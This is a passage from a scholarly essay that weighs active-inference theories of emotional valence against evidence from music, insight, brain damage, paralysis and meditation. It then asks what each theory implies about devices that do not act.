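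Any theory that identifies valence with a momentary change in F has difficulty explaining this persistence. A student learns her grade in a second, after which her F should stop changing, but she may still be pleased at dinner. Joffily and Coricelli could attribute the later feeling to mood. They could also argue that F keeps changing as the student works out what the grade means for her degree and her family. Researchers could test the second explanation by asking students what they were thinking about as well as how they felt. *Mood as Representation of Momentum* instead treats mood as the cumulative effect of unexpected outcomes.

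The exam study supports the importance of expectations but does not distinguish between the theories. A grade higher than a student predicted is both a better outcome than expected and evidence that the student's way of studying works. The students could not change the grade when they saw it, but they could still change their plans for the next exam.

### Pleasure in listening and watching

People listening to recorded music can't influence what comes next and win nothing, but they still form expectations about the next note. Researchers can estimate these expectations with statistical models of music. Under such a model, uncertainty is how surprising the next note will be on average, and surprise is how improbable that note turns out to be.

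In 2019, Gold and colleagues reported that listeners prefer melodies that either fulfil uncertain expectations or violate confident ones. Cheung and colleagues found the same pattern that year with chord sequences from pop songs, after removing the lyrics and tunes so that people would not recognise them. *Auditory and reward structures reflect the pleasure of musical expectancies*, a later imaging study by Gold's group, describes both results.

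The table uses invented figures, in nats, to compare the pattern with a simple version of Van de Cruys's rule in which music feels good when it is less surprising than the listener expected.

| Listener's expectations | What she hears | Expected surprise | Actual surprise | Expected minus actual | Tends to be liked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | Fits them | 2.0 | 0.7 | +1.3 | Yes |
| Uncertain | Violates them | 2.0 | 3.0 | −1.0 | Less |
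| Confident | Fits them | 0.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | Less |
| Confident | Violates them | 0.4 | 3.0 | −2.6 | Yes |

The rule predicts the first row correctly but is badly wrong about the last. Van de Cruys could treat the last row as he treats jokes, in which case the pleasure should arrive slightly after the surprising chord, once the listener has made sense of it. A single rating of a whole melody cannot show when the pleasure arrives. Gold's group suggests that forming and testing predictions is itself rewarding, which would explain the last row because listeners learn a lot when a confident prediction is violated.

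*Surprise-related activation in the nucleus accumbens interacts with music-induced pleasantness* also found that, as people listened to three pieces of music, the pleasantness they reported rose at some surprising moments and fell at others. The nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, responded more strongly to surprises in listeners who found the music more pleasant. *Behavioral, Physiological, and Neural Signatures of Surprise during Naturalistic Sports Viewing* found that surprise was associated with enjoyment, wider pupils and activity in brain regions linked to dopamine, and that its effects varied with whether the surprise supported or contradicted viewers' current beliefs.

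Imaging studies of music only partly agree. Cheung and colleagues found that uncertainty and surprise affected the auditory cortex, amygdala and hippocampus, but not the ventral striatum. Gold's later study, which used short excerpts from many genres and periods, however, found that ventral striatal activity rose with liking. According to the summary in *The musical brain, volume II*, the striatum also seems to carry reward signals that depend on musical expectations. These results do not identify the quantity that makes music pleasant, because any theory in which valence depends on expectations would predict some such signal.

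These experiments also can't show that pleasure occurs without a model of one's own actions. A listener lying still in a scanner can attend to the bass or the melody, which active inference treats as a covert action. She could also tap her foot, ask to leave or plan her evening. Her brain still regulates her heart and breathing, and the strongest musical pleasures often come with goosebumps. Any of these might be necessary for what she feels. The experiments do show that she can enjoy something without controlling it, so pleasure doesn't always need a visible choice, though Hesp and colleagues never claimed that it does.

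Instructing her to attend only to the melody would not remove her plans, since she could still disobey. Even if she were so absorbed that she considered no alternatives, her brain would still have developed through choosing and acting. Whyte and colleagues' proposal about consciousness would apply to her too, because it requires only that a belief *could* inform a choice.

### Pleasantness without viewers

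One recent study appears to measure pleasure in passive viewers with a model that contains no actions. Ushio, Onishi and Yanagisawa (2026), in *Free Energy-Based Modeling of Emotional Dynamics in Video Advertisements*, analysed 1,059 fifteen-second food advertisements from Japanese television. Software divided each advertisement into scenes and recorded what each contained, such as a logo, a close-up or a catchphrase. The researchers then trained a statistical model with five hidden states to predict the sequence of these elements.

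The researchers define the pleasantness of a scene as the divergence between the model's belief before the scene and its corrected belief afterwards. For the woman who looked out at the wet pavement, this would be 0.27 nats, the amount by which F fell when she changed her mind, so the idea resembles Joffily and Coricelli's. Pleasantness rose with the presence of logos and product names, more clearly in the sound than in the pictures. They also sorted the advertisements into three groups by their emotional patterns. One group, for example, had a brief peak of pleasantness that faded on repeated viewing.

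No viewers took part in the study. Ushio and colleagues present this as an advantage, because advertisers could analyse a video without collecting ratings, and they leave validation against ratings to future work. Until then, it is unknown whether the pleasantness score matches what viewers feel. A logo may score highly only because it indicates which part of the advertisement the model has reached. The score is also a divergence, which cannot be negative, so it cannot register a scene as unpleasant. The study therefore gives no evidence about whether people can feel pleasure without policies.

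### The pleasure of suddenly understanding

Insight, the "aha" moment when a solution suddenly comes to mind, is a promising test because it is usually pleasant and often involves no reward. Doulfoukar, Pezzulo and Stuyck (2026), in *Unveiling the Aha! moment*, simulated insight with a card game. On each trial the agent matches a card to one of four others and learns whether it was right, without being told the rule. The rule is to choose the card that shares no features with the first, rather than the more obvious match by shape, colour or number.

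The agent starts with a count of 2 for each obvious rule and 1 for the hidden rule, so the hidden rule has a probability of 1/7, or about 0.14. After each result, it slightly raises the counts of the rules that fit. Even a result that fit only the hidden rule would add just 0.5 to its count, raising its probability to 0.2. Without a further mechanism, the agent gradually becomes less sure of what to do and then recovers. In one run it worked out the rule at trial 33.

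A second kind of agent also checks after each trial whether its past observations would be better explained if it had favoured one particular rule from the start. If adopting that rule would lower F by more than a set threshold, the agent transfers all its counts to the rule. This procedure, Bayesian model reduction, uses no new data. In one run, the transfer happened after trial 25, when the agent's uncertainty was high. F then dropped sharply and the agent's confidence jumped. Some agents committed to a wrong rule this way and took a long time to abandon it, which resembles false insights in people.

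The agent's precision (its confidence in the scores of its plans) also jumps. Doulfoukar and colleagues calculate part of this change as (π − π₀) · (−G), which is algebraically the same as affective charge, so Hesp and colleagues' theory implies that the insight feels good. Joffily and Coricelli's theory implies this because F falls, and Van de Cruys's theory implies it because the agent had been stuck and had reason to expect little progress. The forecast theory can also explain it if the agent now expects the remaining trials to be easy. Because one event can fit all these accounts, they would be hard to distinguish with an experiment on ordinary insight.

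Doulfoukar and colleagues compared the simulated agents with people from an earlier experiment by Öllinger and colleagues, using only those who had reported an insight. Nobody had recorded when the insight happened, so they took its time to be the first trial of each person's final run of correct answers. The median was about trial 55 for people and 38 for the simulated agents. At the insight, the variability of people's choices among rules fell by about 1.22 bits, compared with 1.43 bits in the simulation. They did not fit the model to individual people or to ratings of pleasure, so the data support a claim about how confidence changes but don't show whether that change is what feels good.

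A better test would use a puzzle whose solution is bad news. Suppose people playing for a prize suddenly understand the rule, and it implies that their strategy will fail and that only worse ones are left. Their F about the rule falls, but probability shifts towards plans with worse scores, so their affective charge is negative. A moment of pleasure before the disappointment would suggest that understanding can please people without making their plans look better. Researchers would have to ask about the puzzle and the prize separately, since people can feel pleased and disappointed at once.

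### Does choosing add pleasure?

Most of the gambling studies let people choose, but did not vary whether they could. Leotti and Delgado varied this in *The Inherent Reward of Choice* (2011). One symbol meant that participants would choose between two keys, and another meant that the computer would choose for them. Average payoffs were the same either way. Participants liked the choice symbol more, and their ventral striatum and the dopamine-producing region of their midbrain were more active while they waited to choose.

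The prospect of choosing seems to be pleasant in itself, but this doesn't show that pleasure requires choice. The experiment also doesn't clearly support affective charge. If the two keys were equally good, both plans had the same score, and the charge would be zero. But participants may have believed that one key was better, or that they could learn which was, and then choosing would have had some value for them.

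The rate of progress may also matter more when people feel responsible for it. *The Relative Weighting of Position and Velocity in Satisfaction* found in a questionnaire study that the speed of a change affected satisfaction more when the person controlled the outcome than when something external did. This fits the account of Kiverstein and colleagues, which connects error reduction with an agent's skills. But speed still affected satisfaction when the outcome was outside the person's control.

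A direct test would give two people the same experiences but let only one of them choose. One would play Rutledge and colleagues' gambling game while the other watched, knowing the same odds and winning or losing the same money. If unexpected results changed both people's happiness equally, affective charge would not easily explain this, since the watcher has no gambling plans to compare. If the watcher's happiness barely changed, that would be evidence that comparing plans contributes to feeling. Even then, the result would only show the effect of particular plans, because the watcher could still plan in general.

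The best-known imaging evidence for confidence in plans comes from Schwartenbeck and colleagues (2015). Participants chose between accepting a small offer and waiting for a larger one, at the risk of losing both. The researchers fitted an active inference model to these choices and calculated how precision changed from moment to moment. The changes correlated with activity in the midbrain, which contains many dopamine neurons. Doulfoukar and colleagues rely on this result when they interpret the jump in their agent's precision as a burst of dopamine.

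Brain imaging measures blood oxygen, so it shows dopamine activity only indirectly. Dopamine activity also follows reward prediction errors, which often change together with confidence, as when a good offer makes the decision easy. Above all, the experiment related precision to choices and brain activity but did not test whether people felt better when their precision rose. A future experiment could add the slider from the gambling game to Schwartenbeck's task and compare how well affective charge and reward prediction error predict happiness. That would test Hesp and colleagues' definition more directly than any of the experiments described here.

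## Evidence from brain damage and paralysis

The volunteers in these experiments could all move, plan and describe their feelings, but illness or injury sometimes removes one of these abilities and leaves the others. If Solms and Friston are right that feeling arises in the upper brainstem, people with almost no cortex should still feel good and bad. If valence requires movement, completely paralysed people should have no good or bad feelings.

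### Children born with almost no cortex

In hydranencephaly, a fetus loses most of its cerebral hemispheres, for example because of a stroke in the womb, and fluid fills the space. The brainstem usually survives. Doctors have often classed children with the condition as vegetative, meaning awake at times but aware of nothing. Merker (2007), in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex*, argues that this is a mistake, and that an upper brainstem system for choosing the next act can support consciousness without a cortex.

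He relies partly on the neurologist Alan Shewmon and two colleagues, who assessed four children with the condition and judged all four to be conscious. Merker also read more than 26,000 messages in an internet group for parents, saved about 1,200 that he found informative, and spent a week with five of the families, whose children were between ten months and five years old. The children smiled and laughed when something pleased them, and they cried or arched their backs when something didn't. An adult they knew could build up a game until smiles turned into giggling and then great excitement. Some children showed signs of pleasure as they kicked hanging trinkets to make a noise or worked a toy with a switch.

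These numbers are small, and Merker chose which messages to keep. Aleman and Merker (2014), in *Consciousness without cortex*, gathered evidence more systematically by surveying 108 caregivers through forums that served about 200 families. The table shows some of their answers.

| Question about the child | Answered yes | Number answering |
|---|---|---|
| Feels pain? | 96% | 92 |
| Cries? | 91% | 99 |
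| Smiles? | 89% | 95 |
| Knows family members from strangers? | 83% | 94 |
| Shows fear or dislike? | 67% | 93 |
| Anticipates events? | 37% | 90 |
| Activates switches purposefully? | 31% | 88 |
| Can make choices? | 27% | 89 |
| Has ever turned to, touched or rubbed a part of the body that hurt? | 9% | 90 |

Caregivers reported signs of feeling much more often than signs of choice. But the children usually have severe cerebral palsy and poor sight, so many could not reach for a toy even if they wanted it. The difference is therefore weak evidence that most of them feel without choosing, which would count against any theory that ties valence to plans. Two thirds of caregivers also said that their child could call attention to him- or herself, mostly by making a noise. One boy squealed when his family was in the kitchen until someone came to talk to him. That looks like an action chosen for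 its effect, although a habit of squealing when alone would look the same.

Parents who volunteer for a survey through a support group may see more in their children than a stranger would. Aleman and Merker reply that parents inclined to exaggerate could easily have reported once seeing their child rub a sore spot, but 91 per cent said they had not. This is a fair check on whether parents exaggerate what their children do, but a weaker check on whether they interpret it correctly. Of 98 respondents, 58 described their child's general mood as happy, and a parent can report every smile accurately and still be wrong about what causes it.

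Some of the children have remnants of cortex, which might explain their behaviour. Merker answers that their abilities don't match the parts of the cortex that survive. The disease often spares some visual cortex and rarely spares auditory cortex, yet the children generally hear well and see badly. In the survey, 93 per cent of caregivers said their child could hear, but only 31 per cent said without qualification that their child could see. The brainstem's own hearing pathway is intact, while the optic nerve is often damaged. Merker also describes a girl whom the neurologist Eduard Gamper studied in the 1920s, who smiled in the ordinary human way. An examination after her death found no nervous tissue above the thalamus, a relay station just above the brainstem, and showed that the thalamus itself had not worked.

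In adults, by contrast, extensive damage to both hemispheres typically causes a vegetative state, as Merker acknowledges. He thinks this happens because the injury disrupts brainstem circuits that normally receive signals from the cortex, whereas the children's brainstems developed without such signals. This seems plausible, but it means the children's cases may show that a brainstem can support feeling if it has never had a cortex to rely on, without showing that the brainstem does so alone in an ordinary adult.

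### Small lesions and electrical stimulation

In adults, the evidence for the brainstem's role in consciousness comes from comparing the effects of damage to different parts of the brain. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield and his colleague Herbert Jasper treated epilepsy by removing large pieces of cortex under local anaesthetic, talking to their patients as they worked. They based their 1954 book on 750 such operations, and according to Merker they never saw the removal of cortex interrupt a patient's consciousness. But each patient kept a great deal of cortex, so the operations show only that consciousness doesn't depend on any one of the pieces removed.

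Much smaller injuries to the brainstem's arousal system can cause coma. Solms writes in his précis that damage to just two cubic millimetres reliably abolishes consciousness, citing Fischer and colleagues (2016). They compared 12 patients whose brainstem injuries had caused coma with 24 whose brainstem injuries had not. Ten of the 12, but only one of the 24, had damage to a small area towards the back of the pons, the middle part of the brainstem. Two cubic millimetres is the volume of this area. The injuries themselves were larger, so nobody has shown that damage to two cubic millimetres alone causes coma.

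Solms and Friston placed the smallest coma-causing lesion in the periaqueductal grey, the midbrain region where, on their theory, all the body's needs compete for priority. A year later, Solms placed it in or near the parabrachial nuclei of the pons, which fits the comparison of 36 patients better. The location matters because a lesion in the periaqueductal grey would tie consciousness to the ranking of needs, whereas a lesion in the pons shows only that consciousness depends on arousal, which hardly anyone disputes.

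The neuroscientist Christof Koch holds that the arousal system enables consciousness without supplying its contents. Solms replies that the cortex cannot be conscious without the brainstem, but the brainstem can be conscious without the cortex. He calls this a double dissociation, the standard test for showing that two functions are separate. It is a single dissociation, because brainstem damage abolishes every kind of consciousness and no injury abolishes feeling while leaving thought and perception conscious. His argument therefore rests on the claim that feeling survives without a cortex, and the human evidence for that claim comes from children born with little or no cortex.

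Brain stimulation provides a different kind of evidence because patients can say what they feel. Surgeons sometimes implant electrodes deep in the brain to treat pain or movement disorders, and a current in the wrong place can change how a patient feels within seconds. Solms and Friston write that stimulating the periaqueductal grey produces the most intense feelings known to man, but they cite reviews and don't say how many patients reported this. Solms's main specific example is a sudden suicidal depression that lasted only while the current was on. It comes from a report by Blomstedt and colleagues on one patient, whose electrode was in the substantia nigra, a dopamine-producing region of the midbrain, not the periaqueductal grey.

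Even so, a patient's statement that despair began when the current was switched on is better evidence of feeling than a smile. But such patients have a cortex, and the substantia nigra is part of circuits that run through the forebrain, so stimulation could cause despair by changing activity there. Solms also argues from the fact that most psychiatric drugs act on chemicals such as serotonin and dopamine, which brainstem neurons release. The same objection applies, because those neurons release much of their serotonin and dopamine in the forebrain.

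### Does emotional behaviour prove feeling?

In response to Merker, the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini distinguished creature consciousness (roughly, being awake and responsive) from phenomenal consciousness (having experiences). His *Consciousness in Children without Cerebral Cortex* reproduces a letter from a woman who had raised a child with hydranencephaly to the age of four and felt that he had ignored reality. In the discussion that followed, a reader objected that a child's responses to its surroundings don't prove that it has experiences.

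In pseudobulbar affect, a condition that can follow strokes and other brain damage, people burst into tears or laughter that doesn't match how they feel. Some say they were not sad at all while they were sobbing. The damage frees the brainstem circuits that produce crying from their usual control, and these circuits can evidently run without the feeling. If this can happen in an adult who can report what they feel, a child's crying is not conclusive evidence of feeling.

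Merker's best reply is that the children's emotions suit their circumstances. They laugh at a favourite game and fuss when left alone, whereas an attack of pseudobulbar crying can begin for almost no reason. He also notes that many of the children have absence seizures, which briefly leave them blank and unresponsive. One parent said that her daughter was "off talking with the angels", and most caregivers who answered the survey question found it easy to tell when the child was back. Aleman and Merker infer that the child must be returning to consciousness. A sceptic could say that the child becomes responsive again, but that this responsiveness may not involve experience.

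The neuroscientist Francisco Aboitiz and two colleagues raise a related doubt in a commentary printed with Merker's article. They accept that the brainstem could provide a brief, primitive awareness connected with alertness, but they find it hard to imagine a conscious process with no identifiable objects in it. They think the cortex and other forebrain regions have to sustain the state and give it objects. Solms would answer that a feeling can exist without an object. A person can feel anxious before she knows what she is anxious about, and in his view the cortex adds the object.

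Solms answers the more general doubt by saying that nobody can be certain that another person is conscious, and that no standard of proof is higher than a person's own words. He thinks we should therefore accept that the upper brainstem generates the feelings that stimulated patients describe, and then interpret the children's behaviour in the same way. The two kinds of evidence support each other, but the patients who can report their feelings have a cortex, and the children without one can't report anything.

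Doctors have to decide whether to give pain relief before the question is settled. Merker says that parents often meet with surprise when they ask for pain relief for a crying child during a procedure. Kanwaljeet Anand, a paediatrician, adds in another commentary that doctors used to operate on newborn babies without adequate anaesthesia, partly because they thought the cortex was too immature for pain. Wrongly denying that a child feels pain does much more harm than giving an unnecessary painkiller, so a modest probability that these children feel pain is enough to justify treating it, though not enough to use them as proof of a theory.

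### Pain that is no longer unpleasant

Evidence for the cortex's role comes from pain asymbolia, in which a person still senses pain but no longer finds it unpleasant. Berthier, Starkstein and Leiguarda described six such patients in 1988, all with damage on one side of the brain that included the insula. The patients could detect painful stimuli but reacted inadequately or not at all to them anywhere on the body. They also failed to respond to threatening gestures.

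The condition matters for theories of valence because it separates the sensation of pain from its unpleasantness. It also seems to show that an intact brainstem is not enough for pain to feel bad. Solms replies that feeling survives the loss of the insula. He cites a study by Damasio, Damasio and Tranel of a man who still felt pain and pleasure and had vivid emotions after encephalitis destroyed his insula on both sides. This should not have been possible if the insula were the source of feeling.

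Berthier and colleagues interpreted asymbolia as a disconnection, in which the damage prevents information about pain from reaching the systems responsible for emotion. Those systems could then be in the brainstem, and the patient could still feel fear or grief about other things. Balduzzi also explains asymbolia as the loss of a pathway. But some nerve fibres carry injury signals from the spinal cord directly to the midbrain, including the periaqueductal grey, bypassing the insula. If the brainstem generated the unpleasantness of pain by itself, those signals should have been enough, and a defender of Solms has to explain why they were not. Perhaps the brainstem of an adult who has always had a cortex comes to depend on it, as Merker suggests for the vegetative state.

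Pain asymbolia might fit the view of Kiverstein and colleagues, who connect valence with readiness to act. The patients still sensed pain but lost both its unpleasantness and the urge to pull away from it. However, they could have lost the urge because they lost the unpleasantness, so the condition doesn't show which depends on which.

The brainstem is very probably necessary for feeling, and the evidence from the children makes it more likely than not that some feeling can occur with little or no cortex. It is much less clear that the brainstem produces all the valence in an intact brain.

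### Awake and unable to move

Anaesthetists often give drugs that block the signals from nerves to muscles, so the patient lies still during surgery. These drugs don't affect consciousness. If the anaesthetic is too weak or stops working, the patient may wake up and be unable to move, speak or breathe without a ventilator.

Pandit and colleagues (2014), in *5th National Audit Project (NAP5) on accidental awareness during general anaesthesia*, collected a year of reports of such awareness from public hospitals in the United Kingdom and Ireland. They estimated that patients reported awareness after about one general anaesthetic in 19,000. The rate was about one in 8,000 with a muscle blocker and one in 136,000 without one. The obvious explanation is that a patient who can move alerts the staff, who then deepen the anaesthetic.

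Three quarters of the experiences lasted less than five minutes, but about half of the patients felt distress at the time, and about four in ten suffered longer-term psychological harm. Distress was particularly likely when patients noticed the paralysis, even without pain. These are clear cases of strong negative valence in people who could not move at all. Balduzzi also counts them as suffering, because the drug leaves the body's internal signals intact.

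The audit relied on patients who came forward, some of them long after the operation, and their memories may not be accurate. Patients who were awake but not distressed may also have been less likely to come forward, which would make the proportion in distress too high. It is therefore uncertain how common the suffering is, but a few well-attested cases would be enough to show that paralysed people can suffer.

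Paralysis therefore counts against a theory on which feeling requires movement, but it fits the theory of Hesp and colleagues well. A patient who wakes during surgery tries to move a finger or shout, and nothing happens. She scores these plans highly but keeps getting evidence that she isn't carrying them out. Her confidence in her action model should collapse, which on their account is what feeling bad is. The particular horror of paralysis without pain gives this idea some support, though a patient who believes the surgeon is about to cut her open has other reasons to be afraid.

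### Well-being in locked-in syndrome

Locked-in syndrome is a lasting paralysis, usually caused by a stroke at the front of the pons. The stroke cuts the pathways from the brain to the muscles but spares the area further back where damage leads to coma. Patients are fully conscious but can't speak or move their limbs, and most communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down.

For *A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome patients*, Bruno and colleagues (2011) invited 168 members of a French patients' association to answer a questionnaire. Patients rated their well-being from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before the syndrome). Ninety-one replied (54 per cent), but the researchers excluded 26 who did not answer the questions on quality of life. Of the remaining 65 patients, 47 described themselves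 as happy (median rating +3) and 18 as unhappy (median −4).

About 72 per cent of those who gave usable answers were happy, but these happy patients made up only 28 per cent of the people invited. Unhappy patients may have been less willing to reply, and the association may not represent everyone with the condition. Patients also needed someone else, often a person they depended on for care, to read the questions and record their answers. Those who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier, which could mean that people adapt or that unhappy patients die sooner or leave the association. Not all the answers suggested contentment, since 58 per cent did not want resuscitation if their heart stopped.

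Even if every non-respondent was miserable, 47 people with almost no movement called themselves happy. The scale measures how people judge their lives, not how good they feel at any moment, but it would be odd for someone who never felt pleasure to place herself near the best period of her life. Adaptation is also to be expected if valence depends on a comparison with expectations, as Van de Cruys proposes, because a patient who no longer expects to walk is not disappointed when she can't.

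These patients still act, however. They can use eye movements to ask for music, argue and sometimes write books. They also choose what to think about and attend to. Patients who lose even their eye movements would be a stricter test, but they can't answer a questionnaire by ordinary means.

### Pleasure while doing almost nothing

Deep meditative absorption may come closer to feeling without choice. In Buddhist traditions, meditators concentrate on a single object, such as the breath, to enter states called jhanas. They describe strong joy, a loss of interest in their surroundings and the fading of inner speech. They may sit still for a long time with no wish to do anything else, though they aren't paralysed.

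*Case Study of Ecstatic Meditation* (Hagerty et al., 2013) examined these states in one experienced meditator, using brain imaging and recordings of electrical activity. His brain activity changed soon after he entered each state, and he reported extreme joy while activity rose in the nucleus accumbens, the reward region that also responded to music in the experiments described earlier. The researchers considered and rejected several external means by which he might have been stimulating his reward system, and concluded that he was doing it by thought alone. A single case can show that such a state is possible, but not how common it is or whether other meditators reach it the same way. A meditator who has spent years pursuing a joyful state also has reason to describe his experience as joyful.

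Laukkonen and Slagter (2021), in *From many to (n)one*, suggest that the brain normally spends much of its effort predicting the future or what would happen in other circumstances, and that meditation gradually reduces this. Concentration gives high precision to what is present, such as the breath, and less to everything else, so the mind stops elaborating its models of past, future and self. Deane, Miller and Wilkinson (2020), in *Losing Ourselves*, compare the loss of self in meditation with depersonalisation, in which people also lose their ordinary sense of self but feel wretched. They attribute depersonalisation to the brain's inference that it can no longer control its own condition. A meditator who has chosen to let go of the self, and can do it reliably, has no reason to infer this.

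Both proposals were made to fit existing reports of meditation, and neither specifies how much pleasure a given change in precision should produce. In the second, the pleasure depends on a lasting sense of control, which still involves a model of action. The first could be read as not needing one, since a brain that has stopped predicting alternatives would have no policies to compare. However, holding attention on the breath is itself a covert action. On Hesp and colleagues' theory, a meditator who finds that she can control her attention better and better gains confidence in her plans and should feel good.

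Traditional descriptions of the jhanas make this explanation harder to defend. In the first jhana, the meditator still directs attention to the object. In the second, the meditator stops directing attention, but the joy remains. Joy fades in the third, and the fourth is equanimity, which is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If the description of the second jhana is accurate, pleasure continues when the meditator no longer chooses where to attend, and affective charge cannot easily explain why. The progression to neutral calm would fit Joffily and Coricelli's account, since a mind that has settled completely has no free energy left to lose. But a person who has stopped noticing her choices may still be making them, as a practised driver steers without noticing, and present studies can't distinguish this from a brain that has stopped choosing.

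The patients who woke during surgery, the locked-in patients and the meditator in the scanner had all learned to act long before they were studied. Their brains may have kept comparing possible actions even when their muscles didn't obey or nothing seemed worth doing. By contrast, most of the children with hydranencephaly never had a working cortex. But according to Merker, the brainstem system that makes them conscious exists to select the next action, so if he is right, they do have a mechanism for choosing. It is not known whether that mechanism represents its options in advance or only acts on the strongest impulse.

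Better studies of these groups could reduce some of the doubts, but they could not settle whether valence requires a model of one's own actions. The decisive case would be someone who had never modelled her own actions but could tell us how she felt. Telling us, even by blinking, would mean choosing what to say, and she could not do that without modelling her own actions.

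## What each theory says about a device that does not act

For a system that has never modelled its own actions, we can only work out what each theory's definition of valence implies. This takes care because "it does not act" can mean at least four things, and a device that does not act in one sense may act in another.

### Four meanings of acting

Most people would take acting to mean moving. In that sense, a patient under a muscle blocker does nothing.

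Acting can also mean influencing things outside oneself. This doesn't always require movement, since a paralysed person can write through a computer that reads her brain activity. Taken literally, though, this definition covers every electrical device, because they all warm the room. A more useful test is whether a device's output can change what it later receives. A radio's heat, for example, has no effect on the broadcast.

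In active inference, acting often means choosing among policies that the system models, whether or not anything moves. Acting can also mean doing what is needed to avoid breaking down or dying. A system can act in one of these senses without the other, since a bacterium keeps itself alive without comparing plans, while a chess program compares thousands of plans but does nothing to stay switched on.

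Robinson, Corcoran and colleagues (2025), in *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, show how broad the choosing sense can be. They describe a theory on which active inference is necessary for any change in what a person is conscious of. They count as active inference "any policy-guided gain control". Gain is how strongly neurons respond to a signal, and it corresponds to precision. Moving one's eyes to another part of a picture counts, and so does attending to its colour with one's eyes still. Interpreting the picture, imagining something or generating predictions counts only if a policy guides it. They suspect that stopping all active inference in a person would make her unconscious.

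Their planned experiment uses an illusion in which a still target at the edge of vision disappears from awareness while a pattern moves around it. In the active condition, people shift their gaze to where the target was. In the passive condition, they keep their eyes still while the experimenters move the whole display to reproduce the same input to the eye. The theory predicts that the target will reappear sooner in the active condition, and finding no difference would be strong evidence against the theory. The paper reports no results yet. Even a clear success would show only that looking for something speeds up awareness of it, because a person who holds her gaze still is also following a policy.

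### Four devices

The frozen device keeps running but recomputes the same values at every step, so it stays forever in whatever state its designers think most pleasant.

The passive predictor receives a stream of inputs, such as recorded music, and learns to predict them. It has no policies and sends nothing out. Joffily and Coricelli's slot-machine agents are passive predictors.

The closed planner is a sealed computer that runs a simulated world, such as the hiker's foggy mountain, and an agent that models routes and chooses among them. Nothing the agent does affects anything outside the computer, which runs on mains electricity.

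The disconnected brain belongs to a living adult whose nerves no longer reach her muscles. It still receives signals from her organs and regulates her heart and hormones.

In the table, "neutral" means that a theory gives the device a valence of zero, and "none" means that the device lacks something the theory requires for valence. An asterisk marks a verdict that a theory's proponents state themselves about such a device or a very similar one. The other verdicts follow from the definitions.

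| Theory | Frozen device | Passive predictor | Closed planner | Disconnected brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joffily and Coricelli | Neutral* | Good while F falls* | Good while F falls | Good while F falls |
| Van de Cruys | Usually neutral | Good when error falls faster than expected | Same rule | Same rule |
| Fernández Velasco and Loev | Good if it forecasts falling error | Good while it forecasts falling error | Same rule | Same rule |
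| Pattisapu and colleagues | Good if its input is better than it expects | Good when inputs are better than expected | Same rule | Same rule |
| Kiverstein and colleagues | None | None | Possible, if its world offers it real opportunities | Possible |
| Hesp and colleagues | None without policies | None | Good when evidence favours its better plans | Same rule |
| Interoceptive inference | None without a body | None without a body | None without a body | Possible |
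| Solms | None | None | None without needs of its own | Possible |
| Balduzzi | Neutral at best* | None* | None* | Possible* |

All nine theories allow the disconnected brain to feel pleasure, so none of them requires movement. Balduzzi considers the paralysed patient and says that the block lies outside the experiencing system. He expects that losing the signals carried by the vagus nerve and the blood would blunt emotion, but that a spinal cord injury, which spares those signals, would not. He cites studies of people with spinal injuries in support, and notes that an older study by Hohmann suggests the opposite.

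### Can a frozen state be pleasant?

Theories that identify valence with a rate of change imply that the frozen device is neutral, because nothing in it changes. Other theories may allow it valence, because the quantities they use can stay fixed. Fernández Velasco and Loev identify valence with a forecast, and a device could hold the same forecast indefinitely. Pattisapu and colleagues define valence as the utility of what an agent observes minus the utility it expected, which would stay positive in a device with a fixed input and a fixed, lower expectation. Affective charge could also persist if the designers gave the device policies and stored their probabilities from both before and after the evidence.

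Even Van de Cruys's rule allows this in an odd case. If the device always expects its error to rise by 2 per step and the error stays constant, its valence is 0 − (−2) = +2 at every step, because the error is always lower than expected. Van de Cruys could answer that the brain learns its expected rate, so it would stop expecting the error to rise, but a frozen device doesn't learn.

The best objection is that a stored number is a forecast only if the system uses it as one. A weather map painted on a wall doesn't predict tomorrow's rain. If the frozen device would behave the same whatever its "forecast" was, it is hard to see why the number should count as an expectation, let alone a pleasant one. This seems right, but it adds a condition to the definitions, none of which specifies how much a system must use a quantity.

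### The passive predictor and the closed planner

Theories about prediction in general have different implications for the passive predictor than theories about choice, needs or the body. The passive predictor also makes it hard to combine Joffily and Coricelli's definition with the theory that Robinson and colleagues are testing. Suppose the predictor is conscious. By the definition, it feels good while its F falls. F cannot keep falling at the same rate forever, so the pleasure must eventually weaken, which is a change in experience. But according to the theory, conscious content cannot change without policies, and the predictor has none. Anyone who accepts both must conclude either that the passive predictor isn't conscious or that valence is not part of conscious content. The frozen device doesn't raise this problem, because a condition on changes in experience does not rule out an experience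 that never changes.

Theories that require choosing differ on the closed planner from those that require keeping oneself going. Hesp and colleagues' equations apply to it without modification. Solms would ask what it needs, since he ties feeling to what an organism must do to stay in existence. Balduzzi rules out feeling in his own simulated bodies because the computer runs on outside power. He also says that his hypothesis would fail if a system that doesn't sustain itself felt good or bad, though it is hard to see how anyone could test this.

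A designer could try to meet this objection without changing the hardware, by having the computer give the agent less processing time as its simulated energy runs down and delete it when the energy reaches zero. The agent's choices would then affect how responsive it is and whether it continues to exist. The power would still come from outside, but so does an animal's food, and an animal's actions matter because they affect how much food it gets. Balduzzi would need to explain why foraging for processing time is different. He might deny that the agent is a subject, which his theory requires separately.

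A further problem is that Balduzzi's formal definition, as printed, requires a system's actions to affect an essential variable but not to be able to restore it. A phone's charge seems to qualify if the phone slows down as its battery empties, because using the phone drains the battery. If the battery gauge controls the slowing, the phone also has an internal signal that its charge is falling. By this definition, a battery-powered passive predictor of the same design would feel bad as it ran down and good when somebody plugged it in. Balduzzi's verbal account excludes both devices, because he says that a self-sustaining system must pull itself back, so he should probably add that requirement to the formal definition.

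### A limit on perpetual pleasure

Shulman imagined pleasure "set to maximum". On Joffily and Coricelli's definition, no setting would achieve this, because a device with constant free energy (F) has neutral valence. Its designers would have to keep F falling, which they could not do indefinitely.

When time passes in steps, valence at step *t* is the previous F minus the present one:

v(*t*) = F(*t* − 1) − F(*t*)

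Adding this up over *n* steps gives

[F(0) − F(1)] + [F(1) − F(2)] + … + [F(*n* − 1) − F(*n*)] = F(0) − F(*n*)

When the valences are added up, the intermediate values of F cancel, leaving the first value minus the last. Suppose a device's F falls from 5 to 4, 3, 2 and 1, and its designers then reset it to 5. Its valence is 1 at each of the four falls and −4 at the reset, for a total of zero. The total is also zero for any other cycle that ends at the F where it began.

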